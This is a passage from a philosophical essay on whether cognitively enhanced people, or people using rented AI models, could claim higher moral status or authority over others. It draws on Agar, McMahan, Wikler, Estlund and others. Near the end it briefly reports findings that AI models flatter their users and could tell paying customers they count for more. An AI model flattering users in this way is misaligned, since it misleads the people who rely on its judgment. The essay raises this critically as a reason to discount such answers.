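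Buchanan finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing because nobody can say what the next threshold would require. Agar replies that we should expect this ignorance. If a status depends on a way of thinking, anyone who properly understood that way of thinking could think that way, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. He compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of arithmetic. Someone who understands the proof can write out its key steps with pencil and paper, not just report the conclusion.

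Agar's argument that higher statuses exist is inductive. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning also seems to have no upper limit. Agar thinks it is like mathematics, where there will always be more to learn, and unlike the English language, which someone could in principle know completely. Since there are three levels from rocks to persons, he considers it unlikely that there are no more in the endless range above us. He compares this with the search for intelligent life on other planets and considers his own argument stronger because it draws on three known examples instead of one.

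Three examples are few, and they do not clearly support a fourth level. Each step so far came with a new kind of capacity, first feeling and then reasoning. People differ widely in how well they reason, but we recognise no levels of status among them. An ability can also keep improving past the point where it matters. For example, British drivers have to read a number plate from 20 metres, and someone who can read it from 40 gets the same licence.

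McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right that more of the same capacities would not give enhanced people higher status, but he thinks enhancement might produce new ones. Many people have believed that humans rank above animals because we have a strong kind of free will that prior causes do not determine. If it turned out that we lacked it and enhanced people had it, they would have the capacity we had used to justify our own higher rank. Enhanced people might also directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view. McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing, and no existing drug or AI model gives anyone either capacity.

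The philosopher David DeGrazia thinks a large enough difference in degree would be enough to support a claim to higher status. He imagines a group of people in 2145 who typically speak 10 to 12 languages, hardly ever act against their better judgment, and judge moral questions as well under stress as at leisure. They call themselves reliable moral agents and consider everyone else haphazard. DeGrazia argues that they would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals. He sees our difference from animals as one of degree too, since even a well-trained dog is slightly accountable in that we can expect it to come when called.

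Buchanan replied that DeGrazia must either accept countless ranks among human beings too, if status rises with every increase in accountability, or say where a second threshold lies. In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2012) answered his critics and granted that Buchanan had made a decent case about dogs. Wilson (2012) observes in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* that the comparison with animals also presupposes that the moral equality assumption is false, so it gives Buchanan little reason to abandon that assumption.

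Terrill (2022), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further than DeGrazia, claiming that anyone who bases status on respect for rational capacities must rank post-persons above the rest of us. But Terrill defines post-persons as beings with a higher status and assumes that they will exist, which Buchanan doubts. Terrill also makes the useful suggestion that people who fear ending up in a lower category have a selfish reason to strengthen protections for beings already in one, such as animals. *Weak transhumanism* mentions an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could instead lower a person's moral status.

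The view that status depends on cognitive capacity also has consequences for people alive now. McMahan observes that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but would not accept killing a severely disabled human being for this purpose, even one with lower capacities than the chimpanzee. He has found no satisfactory defence of this combination of beliefs, and thinks that if sacrificing supra-persons (his term for post-persons) would plausibly be harder to justify than sacrificing us, then status probably does depend on capacity. But someone who is more confident that disabled people are our equals than that supra-persons would be our superiors has a reason to reject the claim about supra-persons.

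### Whether to defer to better minds

Agar says that ordinary people could never check whether higher statuses exist, but that cognitively enhanced beings could. He argues that if these beings sincerely told us that such statuses existed, we should believe them, as a moderately talented student believes a better mathematician. Agar himself still finds it absurd that 0.999…, with the nines continuing forever, equals 1, but he accepts it on the authority of people who know more mathematics.

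The mathematicians' claim that 0.999… equals 1 differs in two important ways from a claim by enhanced people that they count for more. First, anyone who remembers school algebra can follow an argument for the mathematicians' claim. If *x* is 0.999…, then 10*x* is 9.999…, and subtracting *x* leaves 9*x* = 9, so *x* is 1. We could not follow the enhanced people's reasons. Second, mathematicians gain nothing if their claim is true, while enhanced people would gain the first claim on hospital beds, and perhaps on other people's bodies.

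Agar restricts the argument to sincere beings, so it depends heavily on whether ordinary people can recognise sincerity. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that higher statuses exist, that a sincere enhanced being gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that an insincere one always says they exist.

| Share who are insincere | Chance that higher statuses exist, if one says yes | Chance that they do not, if one says no |
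|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 63% | 90% |
| 90% | 52% | 90% |

As insincerity becomes more common, a "yes" becomes almost worthless as evidence, but a "no" remains just as strong because only a sincere being would give that answer. Asking more beings would not help much if they all had the same interest in the result. Sincerity is not enough either, since people often honestly believe what suits them. The Europeans in Hume's example may have sincerely believed that they were superior to American Indians.

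Ordinary people have the opposite bias. McMahan considers the view that nobody could ever outrank us "too congenial to be true", and Douglas points out that our dislike of the idea that someone could is no evidence against it. They are right, but this is a reason to distrust both groups as judges in their own case, not to let one of them decide.

Enhanced people might also disagree among themselves. In DeGrazia's story, some of the people of 2145 think only they are nearly inviolable, while others think all persons are equal. A few cite Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer to argue that every sentient being counts equally. Ordinary people would then have to choose between experts, much as the lay judges did in the experiments on AI debate.

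Even if the enhanced agreed and were right, they might be unable to account to us for their actions. Accountability requires giving reasons that the other party can assess. If Agar is right that we would understand very little of how post-persons justified their choices, we could not tell a justified sacrifice from a murder.

### What a higher status would permit

McMahan argues that hardly anyone literally believes persons are inviolable, although philosophers often call them that. If they were, it seems no one could be more inviolable than they are. But he says most people would accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to save enough others, say 1,000, from murder. He then imagines supra-persons who surpass us mentally by more than we surpass the cleverest animals.

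| Who is killed | Who is saved | Number who must be saved |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person | Ordinary people | 1,000 |
| An ordinary person | Supra-persons | 950 or 900 |
| A supra-person | Ordinary people | 1,100 or even 2,000 |

The privilege in these figures is fairly modest, and it may have nothing to do with status. McMahan also gives supra-persons longer lives and a greater capacity for well-being, so each of them has more to lose. DeGrazia tentatively prefers this kind of explanation. He suggests that all sentient beings may have the same status, and that we should throw a dog off a sinking lifeboat before a person because the person would lose more by dying. Douglas notes that this would not reassure ordinary people much, because if enhanced people had much stronger interests, hospitals might still owe them more, and could refuse ordinary people basic treatment to pay for enhanced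 people's advanced treatment.

Agar expects ordinary people to lose far more than McMahan's figures imply. McMahan discusses "supreme emergencies", in which sacrificing someone prevents a much greater loss, and Agar adds "supreme opportunities", in which the sacrifice brings a great benefit. We allow lethal medical experiments on monkeys but not on people, however useful the results might be. Post-persons might experiment on us, as we do on monkeys, because a close relative makes a good model of a disease. They might also find uses for our brains and bodies that we cannot foresee.

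Agar assumes throughout that post-persons would treat us exactly as morality allows. Ordinary people would therefore have no complaint against them, only against whoever had decided to create them, and that complaint would come too late.

The argument depends on why lethal experiments on people are wrong. They may be wrong because people can reason about what to do, or because nobody has a higher status than people. Only the first reason would still hold after post-persons appeared. Agar prefers the second because we already sacrifice beings of lower status for those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or use monkeys to study Parkinson's disease. But these examples fit both explanations equally well, because carrots and monkeys cannot reason as people do. To decide between the explanations, we would need a case in which a being that can reason has a lower status than another,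 and the only such case is the disputed one of people and post-persons.

Hauskeller has a more basic objection. He thinks people mostly use "moral status" as shorthand for differences in capacities that strike them as morally relevant. A rock has no status because nothing we do can hurt it. If he is right, we should decide what we may do to someone by looking at how the act would affect her. A woman facing a lethal experiment would be as frightened, and would lose as much of her future, whether or not a cleverer being existed.

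Hauskeller also holds that creating post-persons would not be wrong even if they had a higher status, and *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (Douglas, 2012) gives some reasons to agree. Agar predicts that ordinary people would get little compensation for what they lost, because monkeys get little from the research that kills them. But people often mistreat monkeys, and Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. The fairer comparison is with a world in which people treated animals only as morality allows, and animals might be no worse off there than in a world without people.

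Even uncompensated harm might be worth causing. Douglas imagines a world with all the present animals but no people, and a godlike observer who can add people. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but it is not clear that the observer should refuse, because many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. In an earlier article, *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) also argues that although ordinary people might lose some immunity to harm, the distribution of immunity across all beings need not get worse. That would do little to console the people who had lost immunity, especially if they'd had no say.

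Buchanan thinks the outcome would depend on how far moral improvement had kept up with power. If post-persons were morally much better than us, they would not exploit us, and they would understand why we wanted to run our own lives. Giving up the highest status might then be "a good bargain". He thinks the danger is in a transitional phase, when the enhanced would have more power but not enough moral improvement. There is little evidence that greater ability makes people use power with more restraint, so this phase is a more realistic worry than Agar's perfectly moral post-persons.

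### Wikler's moving line

Even if augmented people had the same moral status as everyone else, they might still claim a right to decide for others. Wikler set out the best-known argument for this claim in a 2009 chapter on paternalism and cognitive enhancement. He starts from a practice that most people accept, in which the law protects adults who cannot manage their own money or medical decisions and lets guardians decide for them.

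If guardians had a right to interfere simply because they were more intelligent, clever people could already claim that right over everyone else. So most people would say that competence has a threshold. A person needs enough ability to avoid serious mistakes in ordinary life, and ability beyond that gives nobody a right to interfere. This threshold seems to protect ordinary people from an enhanced majority as well as Buchanan's does.

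But how much ability a person needs depends on the society. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm and badly in a large city, where she has to deal with leases, loans and insurance. People write those documents for readers of roughly average ability. An enhanced majority would write them for its own members, just as it might redesign Buchanan's cooperative scheme. Ordinary people would then start to make serious mistakes, and the majority could restrict their liberty for the same reason we now give for restricting other people's.

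Suppose the ability to manage everyday affairs is scored like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 among unenhanced people.

| Ability that everyday life requires | Unenhanced people who fall short |
|---|---|
| 70 | 2% |
| 85 | 16% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 115 | 84% |
| 130 | 98% |

The table shows how quickly a protected minority could grow to include nearly everyone who was not enhanced, even though nobody's ability changes between the first row and the last. It simplifies, because courts don't decide competence by an IQ score and real life has many tasks of different difficulty.

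A mild version of such higher status already exists in American law, which mostly reserves unregistered private investments for people with more than $1 million in wealth excluding their home, an income above $200,000, or certain qualifications in finance. One reason is that other people may not be able to judge or bear the risks. Most competent adults don't qualify. The rule is tolerable partly because it covers only one kind of deal and the people it restricts can vote for politicians who promise to change it.

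The argument might also extend to politics. We exclude children from elections, and far more capable beings might claim the same right to exclude us. Douglas calls this a kind of "metaharm", because it would widen the range of harms that others could permissibly do to ordinary people.

A minority could remain unenhanced even if everyone had access to enhancement. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, imagines a liberal democracy where genetic enhancements are safe, affordable and voluntary. Many people still refuse them because they distrust governments and large companies, just as some people refused COVID-19 vaccines. The enhanced majority might then cite this refusal as proof that the minority could not look after themselves. Bognar quotes Fukuyama's question about what would happen to political rights if we could "breed some people with saddles on their backs"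 and others with boots and spurs. Thomas Jefferson used the same image in 1826 to deny that some people are born to rule others.

### Gentzel's liberal reply

Gentzel replied to Wikler in 2023 with "the liberal argument to protect cognitive 'normals'". Classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberty of incompetent people for their own good, but it does not allow enhanced people to do the same to normal ones. Gentzel suggests that liberalism could therefore protect groups that lose influence as enhancement makes societies more unequal.

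John Stuart Mill's standard for who should have liberty is a good reply to anyone who claims authority just for being cleverer. In *On Liberty* (1859), a classic defence of liberalism, he asked only that people be adults "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". Someone who can follow an argument and change her mind keeps that ability when her neighbours get better at it.

The reply is less effective if the line between competence and incompetence can move. If life became so complex that ordinary people could not manage it, Wikler could say that they had become incompetent and that liberalism now allowed the majority to step in. Mill's career shows how easily people can misuse such a line. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years and thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern people he called barbarians, as long as it aimed to improve them.

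Gentzel's conclusion is easier to defend if the majority is responsible for the difficulties it creates. Someone who hides a driver's glasses cannot then take away her licence because she sees badly. Similarly, a majority that had made contracts unreadable should have to offer readable ones before citing anyone's confusion as a reason to control them. Usually nobody intends complexity to exclude people, and it often has real benefits, so simplifying everything would sacrifice too much. But the law can also protect people by restricting the stronger side. For example, a cooling-off period leaves the customer free to sign and stops the seller from profiting from a hasty decision.

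Competence also need not have a single threshold. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, in England and Wales, capacity depends on whether a person can make a particular decision at a particular time. Nobody may treat her as incapable merely because her decision seems unwise, or before taking all practicable steps to help her. Under similar rules, an ordinary person in an enhanced society might need help with a mortgage but could still decide whom to marry. The enhanced majority could presumably explain the mortgage well, so it would have little justification for taking that decision away from her.

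### Expertise and the right to rule

Wikler's argument concerns decisions about a person's own life. Augmented people might also claim the right to make laws for everyone, on the grounds that they know best. The political philosopher David Estlund thinks inferring authority from expertise is a fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may be right about what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the authority to order him to eat it.

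Estlund argues that because governments enforce laws, the laws need a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. He also doubts that rule by the best informed would produce better laws. Educated people may share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good, and those biases may be impossible to detect in advance. Augmented people could easily share such biases if they had similar incomes and jobs and used the same AI models.

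Jason Brennan, who defends giving better-informed citizens more political power, compares voters with a jury. A defendant should not have to accept the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence, and he thinks citizens should not have to accept the decisions of ignorant voters. His complaint about bad voting is serious, but a court can replace a careless juror without letting the most intelligent person available decide the case. A government that tested voters' competence would also be tempted to design the test in its own favor. Even Mill, who wanted educated people to have extra votes, insisted that they should never have enough to outvote everyone else.

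People do give experts authority. Airline passengers, for example, have to obey the pilot. She has this authority because an airline appointed her under public rules, and it ends when the flight does. Her skill is a good reason to appoint her, but it does not entitle her to take control of an aircraft without being appointed.

Moral enhancement could make a claim to rule harder to resist, because one of the best reasons not to trust clever rulers is that they may be selfish. If a treatment made people both fairer and better at judging what was fair, others would have less reason to prefer their own judgment. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), Sparrow thought democratic ideals of equality would face a profound challenge if science could reliably identify some people as more moral than others by their biology. He meant this as a warning against moral enhancement, and added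 that even a bogus science of it could give some people unequal access to power.

False claims of moral superiority are the more likely danger, since no drug is known to make people more just. But even real moral superiority wouldn't by itself establish a right to rule. On Pettit's view, people under a kind master are still dominated, and Estlund's question about why knowing better should entitle someone to rule applies to moral expertise as much as to economic expertise. People who really were more moral would probably understand this and accept elections and courts. A ruling group that cited its own virtue as a reason to abolish them would give others good reason to doubt its claim.

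### Claims based on a rented AI model

The arguments about status give very little support to someone whose advantage lies in an AI system she rents, because they depend on a being's own capacities. Porting Bun probably left Sumner's own capacities much the same. A person who needs an AI model to write out the key steps of Gödel's proof does not understand it by Agar's standard. The designers in Ma and colleagues' experiment also did not understand the predictive models they had handed in.

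If renting a system raised people's status, they would lose that status whenever their subscription ended or the network failed. The extended mind thesis would not help much. It counts a tool as part of someone's mind partly because they trust it automatically, so it would give the highest status to the most credulous users. If the important capacities are in the machine, the machine might have some claim to higher status, but renting it gives the user no more of a claim than a king gets from having clever advisers.

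The argument from stronger interests doesn't help her much either, because a subscription may make her life easier but doesn't by itself give her much more to lose by dying than anyone else. She might instead ask the AI whether she counts for more, and appeal to its superior judgment. Ordinary people would then have to judge the company that trained the model as well as the user, because the company would gain if the model said its customers counted for more. Cheng and colleagues found that AI models tend to flatter their users, which is another reason to discount a favourable answer.

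Wikler's argument applies much more easily to rented AI, because the argument depends on what people can do in practice. If most tenants used AI to read their leases, landlords could write 60-page leases, and a tenant without AI would be as lost as if her neighbours had better brains. But AI could also bring her back above the threshold for legal competence. The law lets a short-sighted person drive with glasses, and it could treat someone who understands a lease with an AI model's help as competent to sign it. The model would have to explain the lease, not just tell her to sign. Her competence would also depend on the supplier, which could take away some of her legal independence by closing her account.

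Estlund's objection applies in full to people who claim authority because of their AI. Their case is weaker than that of human experts, because anyone with access to the same model can ask it the same question, while years of experience are hard to hand over. If a council leader says that an AI analysis shows where a new road should go, residents can run the analysis again and add facts that the leader left out. The leader may still have the right to decide, but only because voters or the council granted it. If the supplier has not released the model to the public, residents cannot repeat the analysis, so the council should publish enough of the evidence and reasoning for others to test, or decide without the analysis.

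Sparrow's worry hardly applies to rented AI, because renting a moral adviser does not make anyone more moral. An official could follow its advice only when it suited him and still tell the public that his decisions were as fair as the system's. To check that claim, people would need a record of what he asked, what the system advised, and when he did not follow the advice.
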